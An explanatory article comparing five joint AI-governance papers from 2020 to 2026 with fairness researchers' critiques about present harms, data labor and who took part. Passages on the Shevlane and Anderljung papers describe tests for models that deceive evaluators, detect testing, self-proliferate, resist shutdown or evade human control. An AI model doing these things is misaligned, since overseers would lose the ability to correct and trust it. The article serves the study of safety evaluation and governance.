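# AI Ethics Critiques of Extreme-Risk Framing in Joint Company and University Papers on AI Governance

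## Which joint papers are in dispute, and what did they propose?

Since 2020, employees of AI companies and researchers at universities and policy institutes have co-written papers on how companies and governments should control advanced AI. From 2023 on, the best known of these papers dealt with extreme risk, meaning the possibility of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers who study the harm AI already does objected that the papers focused on a catastrophe that may never happen and on voluntary measures by companies, and left out discrimination, working conditions and the people AI affects. The dispute concerns five papers, which differ considerably in who wrote them and what they propose, so a criticism of one may not apply to another.

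### Two research communities

Fairness and accountability research, also called AI ethics, is the study of discrimination, opacity, labor conditions and responsibility in AI systems already in use. A typical study measures how a product on the market treats different people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Researchers in this field use the term "present harms" for the injuries that AI systems already cause, namely discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance and exploitative work. Many of the people affected never chose to use the system, like a job applicant whom a program filters out before any human reads the application.

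AI safety research is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with more capable future systems. One of its central problems is alignment, or getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. AI companies and a small group of institutes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, produce much of the field's work on governance. Safety researchers rely on forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and comparisons with aviation or nuclear power because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Fairness researchers can usually draw on complainants and records instead.

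### From checking promises to testing for danger

The oldest of the five papers belongs to both fields. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that companies had adopted ethics principles that outsiders could not check. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. For example, a user should be able to check a translation service's privacy promises, and a regulator should be able to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. They opened largely with the concerns of fairness and accountability research, from biased systems to facial recognition.

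Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations. Some concern institutions: independent audits, red teaming (exercises in which testers attack or misuse a system to find its flaws), payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about accidents. Others concern software, such as audit trails that record how a system was built and used, research into how models reach their outputs, and techniques that protect privacy during machine learning. The rest concern hardware: secure chips, a precise account of the computing power behind at least one project, and public money to buy computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot test what companies claim about large systems. Five of the recommendations are for AI developers alone and one is for government funding bodies alone, and the group did not ask any legislature for a new law.

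Of the 59 authors, 16 listed OpenAI, Google or Intel as an affiliation, and most of the others worked at universities and policy institutes. Another author, Heidy Khlaaf, was then at the safety consultancy Adelard and later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that often criticizes the large AI companies. These numbers are only a rough guide to influence, because two of the five corresponding authors were at OpenAI and a third had done part of the work there. According to a note on the title page, the other 54 authors do not necessarily agree with everything in the report.

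*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned to a different subject, how developers could find out whether a model was able to cause a disaster. It defined extreme risks by scale, measured either by direct damage, in the tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or by disruption of the social and political order. Its examples of disruption ranged from war between states to "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". This definition covers much more than human extinction.

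Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. They listed nine abilities to look for: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model and of whether someone is testing it, and self-proliferation means breaking out of the developer's machines and keeping itself running elsewhere. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown. Their rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

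Developers would run these tests on weaker models before a large training run, at intervals during the run, and again before and after release. If the results are bad enough, they should delay or pause training, change their methods, train a smaller model or not release the model. The company's own researchers would do much of the testing because they know the model best and have the most access to it, but outside researchers and independent auditors would also test it. Public authorities would have a smaller role. Regulation might require a minimum testing period before release, and in a mature system a regulator or auditor might have to approve a risky training run.

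Shevlane and colleagues also set aside harms that depend mainly on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, and harms from models that do important tasks badly. They called both important but excluded them for technical reasons, because tests of a model reveal little about the first kind and existing tests for accuracy and robustness already suit the second. But a great deal of fairness and accountability research is about these harms, so an exclusion that looks routine to AI safety researchers looks rather different to people outside that field. The authorship made this look worse, since ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, making this the only one of the five papers with a company majority.

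### A plan for regulating frontier AI

Tests leave open who can make a company act on the results. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, took up that question and produced the most detailed regulatory plan of the five. Shevlane and colleagues had used "frontier" loosely, for models near or beyond the best existing ones and different from them in scale, design or abilities. Anderljung and colleagues tied the word to danger. Frontier AI models, on their definition, are very capable foundation models, ones that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks; the models behind chatbots are the familiar case. They gave four examples of capabilities that might count as dangerous enough:

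- allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with little instruction from the user;
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception and obfuscation.

Because the definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, the rules would apply to a model before anyone knew it to be dangerous. The authors held that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. The term "foundation model" excludes narrow systems, including dangerous ones. The authors' example is a program built to search for toxic compounds, which they thought more targeted rules would suit better. A program that only matches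 faces, or only scores defendants, would also fall outside the definition. The authors conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a statute and suggested the computing power used in training as a first way to identify the models covered.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why regulating AI sector by sector, with one set of rules for hospitals and another for the police, would miss some of the gravest risks. First, capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and users keep finding new ones after release. For example, people discovered that a model solves problems better when they simply ask it to reason step by step. Second, safeguards are hard to make reliable, partly because users find ways around them and partly because the same ability, such as writing copy, can serve a company or a propagandist. Third, models can spread beyond their intended users. In February 2023 Meta offered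 its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. They concluded that regulation has to begin while a company is still developing a model.

They then set out three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards that would involve at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. Governments could later turn these standards into legal requirements. The second is visibility for regulators, who would learn what the companies are building through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a set of increasingly severe ways to secure compliance. The mildest is voluntary certification, which the authors expected to be insufficient by itself. The next is a supervisory authority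 that could investigate companies, fine them and, in bad cases, shut them out of the market. The most severe is requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one. The authors wanted licenses only for the highest-risk activities and thought that requiring them for the systems of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the danger.

They suggested an initial set of standards for companies. Developers should assess each model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, bring in outside experts, match the conditions of release to the assessed risk, and repeat a lighter assessment after release, perhaps every three months. They gave examples of matching release conditions to risk. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale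 pandemic, and order its manufacture by itself, should never go into use, and its developer should consider deleting it.

The paper has 24 authors. Eight listed an AI company as an affiliation. Four of them named OpenAI (one, Gillian Hadfield, alongside the University of Toronto), two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, did the work while an independent contractor for OpenAI. Two were at a law firm, and the other 13 were at universities and policy institutes. Company employees were a minority, but a note credits only three people with writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung of GovAI.

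The same note states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, or any endorsement by an author's employer. Critics therefore cannot treat the passage on licenses as Microsoft's position just because a Microsoft scientist is an author, and defenders cannot assume that all 24 authors support licensing.

### Loss of control and the speed of research

The next paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), came mainly from professors. It first circulated as a preprint in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version the following May. It counts as a joint paper only in a loose sense, because none of its 25 authors listed a company on the title page. Their company ties appear in the acknowledgments. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan joined it after the authors had written the manuscript, and Dawn Song, Trevor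 Darrell and Pieter Abbeel had each founded or led companies.

Their subject is autonomous AI, systems that pursue goals and act in the world with little supervision. In their account, developers train a system with a reward signal that captures only part of what they want, and the system learns to pursue the signal. Meanwhile, competition pushes companies, governments and armies to hand over more decisions and cut expensive human checks. At some point people may no longer be able to intervene, and the authors name human extinction as the most extreme possible outcome. They also expect AI to amplify social injustice, mass manipulation and surveillance.

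Bengio and colleagues asked more of the companies than the two earlier papers of 2023 had. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They said developers should carry the burden of proof by writing safety cases, as aviation and medical-device makers already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. They called on governments to give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development, hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and be ready to license or halt the most capable systems. Strict requirements would take effect automatically once AI reached certain milestones, and relax if progress slowed. Until such laws exist, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments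 that state which specific safety steps they would take if a model showed a specific dangerous ability.

The most recent of the five papers appeared on September 28, 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered what happens as AI systems take over AI research. Better systems would add to the automated workforce, which would build still better systems, and this loop might compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. They focused on the version that better software alone could drive, without new chips, and called the evidence for it preliminary and sometimes mixed. They warned that society might have no time to adapt, that humans might lose oversight of the research and then of the systems, and that whoever held the most capable AI might escape the checks that states, companies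 and branches of government now place on one another.

Chan and colleagues address nearly all their proposals to policymakers. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs and how fast capabilities are growing, and perhaps placing independent auditors inside the companies. They also say governments should develop ways to slow AI development, including conditions for further development, isolated computer networks for some tests, the option to pause particular work in data centers, and means of verifying international agreements. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a short summary of the paper, includes "a speed limit on capabilities growth" among its examples. Their other advice includes emergency plans for job losses and for a loss of control. They also warn that a government could use such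 powers, if badly designed, to hold back every company except a favorite.

Four of the 22 authors listed a company affiliation: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Anton Korinek, who named both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. In *The window for action may close*, a news article for The Next Web, Stan (2026) reported that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Stan added that Dawn Song, listed on the title page under Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research. Counts based on title pages may therefore miss some company affiliations.

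| Paper | Authors by employer | Harm addressed | Main measures | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 59: 16 at OpenAI, Google or Intel; most others at universities and policy institutes | Bias, loss of privacy, unsafe systems, promises nobody can check | Audits, red teaming, bounties, incident sharing, audit trails, academic computing | Mostly developers; also standards bodies, academia and public funders |
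| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 21: 13 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic; 8 at universities, institutes and nonprofits | Extreme risks from misuse or misalignment | Tests for dangerous capabilities and alignment, tied to decisions on training and release | Developers, with outside researchers and auditors; regulators later |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 24: 8 at AI companies; 1 OpenAI contractor; 2 at a law firm; 13 at universities and policy institutes | Severe risks to public safety from frontier AI | Safety standards, reporting, supervision, possibly licenses | Governments and standards bodies; developers carry out the assessments |
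| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | 25: none listed a company; some company ties in the acknowledgments | Large-scale social harm, malicious use, loss of control | A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, safety cases, liability, power to halt development | Governments, companies and funders |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | 22: 4 at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft; 18 at universities, policy institutes and similar bodies | Progress too fast to govern, loss of control, concentration of power | Reporting on automated research, embedded auditors, means to slow or pause it, emergency plans | Governments, with independent auditors |

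The 2020, 2024 and 2026 papers have mostly academic authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* drew one-third of its authors from companies, and only the paper on model evaluation drew a majority from them. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote four of the five papers, and Jack Clark co-wrote three, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

### The two open letters of 2023

Many readers know this dispute from two much shorter documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk were among the signatories. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio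 signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Only the March letter lists governance measures, briefly and near its end.

Much of the best-known criticism responded to these letters, not the papers. For example, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter within days, objecting that it focused on hypothetical risks and neglected the harm that AI companies were already doing. When they replied in March, only the 2020 paper had come out. The paper on model evaluation followed in late May, *Frontier AI Regulation* in July and the Bengio preprint in October.

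People confuse these documents because they overlap in names and subject, but a criticism of one may not apply to another. An objection to the single sentence about extinction does not automatically apply to a paper that counts tens of thousands of deaths, or the decay of public debate, as extreme. The worry that licenses would protect the largest companies applies directly to Anderljung and colleagues, but not to the extinction statement, which does not mention licenses. A complaint first made about the letters may hold for one of the papers, provided someone shows that the paper has the fault in question. For instance, the charge of ignoring biased software fits a definition of frontier AI that excludes narrow systems far better than it fits Brundage and colleagues, who proposed paying people to find bias.

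## Which present harms did critics say the papers left out?

Fairness and accountability researchers object above all to the papers' scope. They hold that a plan for governing AI should deal with the injuries people already suffer from it, and that the best-known plans define their subject so that most of those injuries fall outside. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems already injure people, and researchers know a good deal about who gets hurt and how.
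2. The injuries result from decisions by companies and public bodies, so regulation could reduce them now.
3. The leading proposals on AI safety leave most of these injuries out.
4. These proposals are therefore a poor guide to what AI governance should do.

The conclusion could mean that the proposals are incomplete or that they have their priorities backwards. The three premises are enough to support the first reading. The second also requires the premise that regulators should put harm already under way ahead of a much larger harm that may never happen. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) offers some support for that premise. It says that nobody knows what the newest models will do or how likely each effect is, whereas many harms in particular settings are known and fall mostly on groups that were already marginalized. A safety researcher can accept all of this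 and still reply that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention first.

Neither reading depends on the argument that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms, because a proposal can leave out a harm without drawing attention away from it.

### Whom the critics were answering

The fullest early list of omitted harms is in the reply to the pause letter by Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (2023), written for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the rapid spread of synthetic media (machine-generated text, images and sound), and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They agreed with some of the letter's measures, such as watermarks for synthetic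 media. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists, gig workers and people with post-traumatic stress disorder from filtering model outputs, groups not represented among the papers' listed authors.

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, added to the list in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an article Scientific American first published in August 2023. Their list includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They criticized the one-sentence extinction statement, the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to President Biden that summer, and research reports from Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not name the paper on model evaluation or *Frontier AI Regulation*, though both were already out.

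The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, addressed the whole field of AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short piece in *Science*. They pointed out that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it, could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

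Lazar and Nelson therefore did not object to thinking about future systems. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar later defended such work against the charge that it feeds hype and distracts from present harms. He asked only that it be limited to possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now.

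Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, also addressed the field, by examining an influential 2016 technical paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Raji and Dobbe cite nothing later than 2020, so they were not replying to the 2023 papers. The 2016 paper defined an accident as a case in which designers had one goal in mind but the system they built produced harmful, unexpected results. Raji and Dobbe compared this definition with real accidents, such as one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators put much of the blame on Uber's safety culture, because managers could have checked whether the people minding the cars were paying attention but rarely did. Either those checks or better software might have saved the woman.

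Raji and Dobbe also described harms that happen before anyone uses a system. For example, developers of facial recognition collect millions of faces, and companies pay annotators poorly to label material that is sometimes graphic. Testing the finished model would not reveal either problem. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which surveys the evidence on advanced AI.

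Helfrich (2024) came closest to criticizing a joint paper in *The harms of terminology*, whose subtitle calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Anderljung and colleagues had given that term its best-known definition. Jonas Schuett, one of their co-authors, writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also adopted the term. "Frontier AI" did not always suggest catastrophe. Nerlich (2023) searched for the term in a database of academic articles, and the earliest result was a 2019 article on medicine that asked for ethical guidelines.

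Some critics object to the "frontier" metaphor itself. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued that Americans historically used the idea of a frontier to justify land grabs and exploitation. Their warning about the word is fair, but it cannot show that a policy leaves anyone unprotected, because that depends on how the policy defines what it covers.

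The objection has changed little since 2023, though its list of harms has grown. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) added democratic governance and the limits of the natural environment to the neglected subjects. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products draw attention away from environmental destruction and labor exploitation, and the Tech Policy Lab at her university reprinted her remarks. Apart from Helfrich's article, these texts criticize letters, companies or a whole field, so the third premise still needs checking against the papers.

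### Evidence for three of the harms

The first premise is easier to support than the critics' short articles make it look, since they mostly list harms without documenting them.

A Dutch case is among the best-documented examples of discrimination by an automated system. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on earlier childcare benefit applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data. Strict repayment rules made things worse, because a small mistake could oblige a family to repay a whole year's benefit. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of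 thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The harm came from a mixture of software, rules and officials, which is the kind of case Raji and Dobbe had in mind.

Private employers now face similar claims. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, for age discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue the case on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling was procedural, and the judge did not find that the software had discriminated.

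The best-known evidence of harm to data workers is Billy Perrigo's January 2023 investigation for *Time*. OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label examples of abusive text for a filter that could recognize it. Sama's employees in Kenya read descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for take-home pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Several told Perrigo that the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama said that it had offered counseling. The workers were harmed in the course of making ChatGPT safer for its users.

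Better-paid workers in rich countries have since had disputes over such work too. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in *Wired* that more than 200 contractors who rated answers from Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions.

On job displacement, *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) relies on a study of freelance job posts by Demirci and colleagues (2024). After the release of ChatGPT, weekly posts for writing and for app and web development fell by 21 percent compared with posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. The comparison with manual-intensive work helps separate the effect of AI from a general slump in hiring. But the study counts job posts, not people who lost income, and freelancers are the easiest workers to stop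 hiring. It is good evidence that chatbots reduced demand for some kinds of work early on, but it can't support strong conclusions about employment as a whole.

### A benefits system and the definition of frontier AI

The Dutch scoring model can test the third premise. The table applies each part of Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier AI to this model, then to a hypothetical modern version that a benefits office builds on a leading language model.

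| Part of the definition | Dutch scoring model | Similar system built on a leading language model |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | No: built for one task | Yes |
| Highly capable | No | Yes |
| Could pose a severe risk to public safety | No | Perhaps, through weapons or hacking, but not through benefit decisions |
| What developers would have to test | Nothing | Dangerous capabilities and controllability |

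The Dutch tax authority's model falls outside the paper's scope because it did only one job. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in a footnote that existing law should already cover people who deliberately build dangerous narrow models, and that where it does not, changing the law would be "appropriate and urgent". But they had in mind programs that search for poisons, and nobody at the tax authority set out to build a dangerous model.

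Even if the model had passed that part, it would still fail on severity. The harms Anderljung and colleagues describe are significant physical injury or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. The benefits affair ruined families and brought down a government, but the harm was financial and limited to one country. It would also fall well short of what Shevlane and colleagues call extreme risk.

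The language model underneath the imaginary version might well count as frontier AI. Its developer would then have to test whether it can help someone make a pathogen or whether it deceives its overseers. A model could pass all of those tests and still flag foreign parents more often than Dutch ones. General-purpose models can be biased as well as narrow systems. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, cites a study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models judged people's employability and criminality partly by their dialect. So even where the definition covers a system, the developer's duties would not protect the applicant from this bias.

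A looser definition would help only a little, because it would still exclude simple scoring models, which are not at the frontier of capability in any domain. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes models at the frontier of capability in specialized domains, sets no computing-power threshold, and assesses effects on individuals as well as on society.

### What the papers say about present harms

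Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the complaint. At the end of their summary, they call frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies and write that the risks of current AI systems "should be urgently addressed". They intend their plan to complement that work, and they suggest that existing models could follow versions of the same safety standards. These points take up a few sentences in a paper with more than 30 pages of main text. No chapter heading refers to discrimination, labor or surveillance, and the summary names no agency, law or budget for dealing with current risks.

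Bengio and colleagues give these subjects more room in a much shorter paper. They warn in one paragraph that advanced AI could worsen social injustice and global inequality. In another, they say that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms are already evident, and that dealing with ongoing and emerging harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often share causes and solutions. In one of the nine items of their research program, they call for methods to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many populations AI will affect.

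Bengio and colleagues' section on governance does not mention discrimination, although its proposal to hold developers liable for foreseeable harm could cover a biased model. The main text mentions human workers twice, both times to say that AI may come to match or outperform them on cost.

The 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues is the least open to this criticism, and critics cannot fairly say that it ignored discrimination. Nearly all of its ten recommendations apply to systems already in use, and one deals directly with bias by proposing payments to outsiders who report problems. The idea comes from bug bounties, in which software companies pay for reports of security flaws. A bounty works only where a company offers one and outsiders can try the product, and neither was true of the Dutch tax authority's model.

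Shevlane and colleagues briefly explained why they were leaving out social harms. In 2026, Chan and colleagues discussed job losses, but as a future emergency that governments should plan for.

Labor is the most consistent gap. None of the main proposals in the five papers concerns the pay or treatment of data workers, not even in the 2020 paper, which otherwise raises many of the same concerns as the critics. This omission is odd because the papers recommend more testing and filtering, and people have to do some of that work.

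### Is a division of labor a good enough answer?

Defenders can say that no paper has to cover everything. A proposal on aircraft safety can leave out road deaths without being defective, and a test for pathogen design would be of no use to a benefits office. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued similarly that "AI" is a label for many kinds of automated system, and that a chatbot for children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices. If that is right, a separate regime for frontier models does not slight people harmed by other systems, as long as those systems have their own rules.

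This answers the objection for the Dutch model. Anderljung and colleagues were right that targeted rules suit a narrow system better, and including the model in their definition would have produced the wrong tests.

The answer is much weaker for harms from frontier models themselves. The Kenyan labelers worked on ChatGPT, the freelancers lost work to it, and Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice in general language models. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) sorts harms by type of system and concludes that chatbots built on large language models are the only class with strong links to every category of harm on its list, including harm to labor and the environment. Its table reflects judgment rather than measurement, but it suggests that dividing the work between frontier models and everything else would put many present harms on the frontier side. The joint papers excluded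 those harms because they fell below a threshold of severity, and a division by type of system does not justify that exclusion.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that if "safety" refers only to human extinction, discrimination in policing is by implication not a safety matter for the people who suffer it. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by saying plainly that they were addressing one issue among several, but readers who know only the phrase "AI safety" will not have seen that caveat.

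A division of labor also requires someone to address present harms. Whether anyone did is a question about legislation that a 2023 paper could not settle, but the paper could have specified which existing agencies should act on current risks and what they would need. The modest version of the objection therefore holds for *Frontier AI Regulation* and the paper on model evaluation, holds in part for the paper by Bengio and colleagues, and mostly fails for the 2020 paper, except on labor.

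### Attempts to widen AI safety

Some researchers have tried to remove the division. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked whether AI safety research really is about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In November 2023, they searched two academic databases for work on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. They found nearly 2,800 papers and narrowed them to 383 by reading.

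They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, in which a system fails when its data are messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behavior, which included the papers on existential risk. They concluded that safety research is largely ordinary engineering, like work on aircraft or medicines, and that presenting it as a project about extinction keeps out people who could contribute.

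The review shows that the field is broader than its reputation. It is less useful as a reply to the critics, because a study of how well a classifier handles blurred images does not help a benefit applicant or a data worker. The result also depends partly on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected papers. The search term "robust" is common in machine learning, and they dropped papers that each dealt with one very particular application, a category that would include many studies of hiring or welfare software. They also mostly left out preprints and excluded online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and they acknowledge that this limits their conclusions.

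Hazra and colleagues went further and argued that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the disruption of "human agency and economic dignity in the workforce". They recommended support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work goes into training data, and broad participation in policy to keep companies from capturing it. They also discussed an argument they credit to Kulveit and colleagues (2025). People influence society partly because employers and governments need their labor, so replacing that labor could weaken human control over events even if no AI system misbehaved. This would connect an old concern of labor researchers with the central worry of AI safety. So far it is only an argument, since a fall in freelance job posts does not show a loss of political influence.

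In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that safety research should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that researchers should decide on the merits how much attention to give bias, misinformation and privacy.

Some people oppose widening the term "AI safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana called it absurd to put a threat to civilization under the same name as the question of who appears in generated pictures. Fearnley and Habli made a more careful case in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They compared current usage with the definition in safety science and found that "safety" had expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. *Risk of What?* (2025), by Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven others, traces the pressure for a wider definition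 to governments and researchers who now say that reducing physical harm, as engineers have long tried to do, is not enough for AI.

Even a broader definition of AI safety drew doubts from the critics' side. Vice President Kamala Harris had defined it in a speech to include threats to individuals and communities, and many people applauded her. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was uneasy that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". His worry is reasonable, because a model used to administer benefits can be safe in every engineering sense while the policy it carries out is unjust.

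People on the two sides of this debate have worked together, although their arguments have converged less. Nelson, Hinton and Stuart Russell are all senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Raji and Khlaaf wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) with François, Péran and colleagues, a group that included employees of Google DeepMind and Meta.

Even a wider list of harms depends on who compiles it. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), practitioners in AI safety compiled a list of AI harms from posts on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They warn that the list probably underrepresents harm to older adults, women, people who do not speak English and marginalized communities. They also admit that their jobs drew them toward harms a designer could fix, and that labor economists might have chosen quite different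 ones.

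## Who took no part in writing the papers, and does that weaken them?

Critics also object that specialists wrote the joint papers and chose which dangers mattered, while the people on whom companies and governments use AI had no say. This objection contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who will live under a rule are entitled to help shape it, whether or not they improve it. The second is that specialists who leave these people out will write worse rules, because they lack knowledge these people have.

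A reader can accept one claim and reject the other. Airline passengers arguably have a right to influence safety rules through the politicians they elect, but few of them could improve the design of a wing. A regulator who cared nothing for democracy would still benefit from talking to mechanics, because they know which inspections people skip.

### The authors and the people they consulted

The title page of *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 22 institutions. None is a trade union, a civil-rights group or an organization of data workers. The closest to these is the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into decisions about technology. The other four papers have authors from much the same kinds of employer. An affiliation shows only where an author works, and some authors may have talked to unions or belonged to one.

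The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) presented the paper by Bengio and colleagues, when *Science* published it, as an "expert consensus paper" by 25 of the world's leading AI scientists. This description was loose, since the authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The consensus was also among people who had agreed to put their names to the paper, so it does not show how far other experts agreed.

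Anderljung and colleagues sought opinions from outside their own group. They thanked 35 people for feedback, including three from outside the usual AI safety institutes: Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Jeremy Howard of the research and teaching group fast.ai, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. But the acknowledgments do not record what these three advised or whether the authors followed it. All three are also AI specialists, so consulting them does more to address the complaint that the authors heard only one school of experts than the complaint about affected communities.

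The same paper calls for "detailed input from academia and civil society" before governments begin to carry out any of its proposals. It suggests public requests for comment and recommends including many interest groups in rulemaking to protect against regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favor the industry it regulates. The writers also said that deciding exactly what the rules should cover was not their role.

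This position is reasonable for a proposal. Twenty-four people may publish their ideas without asking a union first, just as unions may publish theirs without asking OpenAI. The claim about rights applies mainly to governments, once they start turning proposals into policy.

However, by the time a government asks for comments on frontier AI, someone has already chosen that subject. A welfare group could then say how regulators should treat a model that might design pathogens, but would find it hard to argue that they should deal with benefits software first. Anderljung and colleagues' minimum list of people to involve in writing standards includes consumer representatives but does not mention workers.

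### The civil society letter of October 2023

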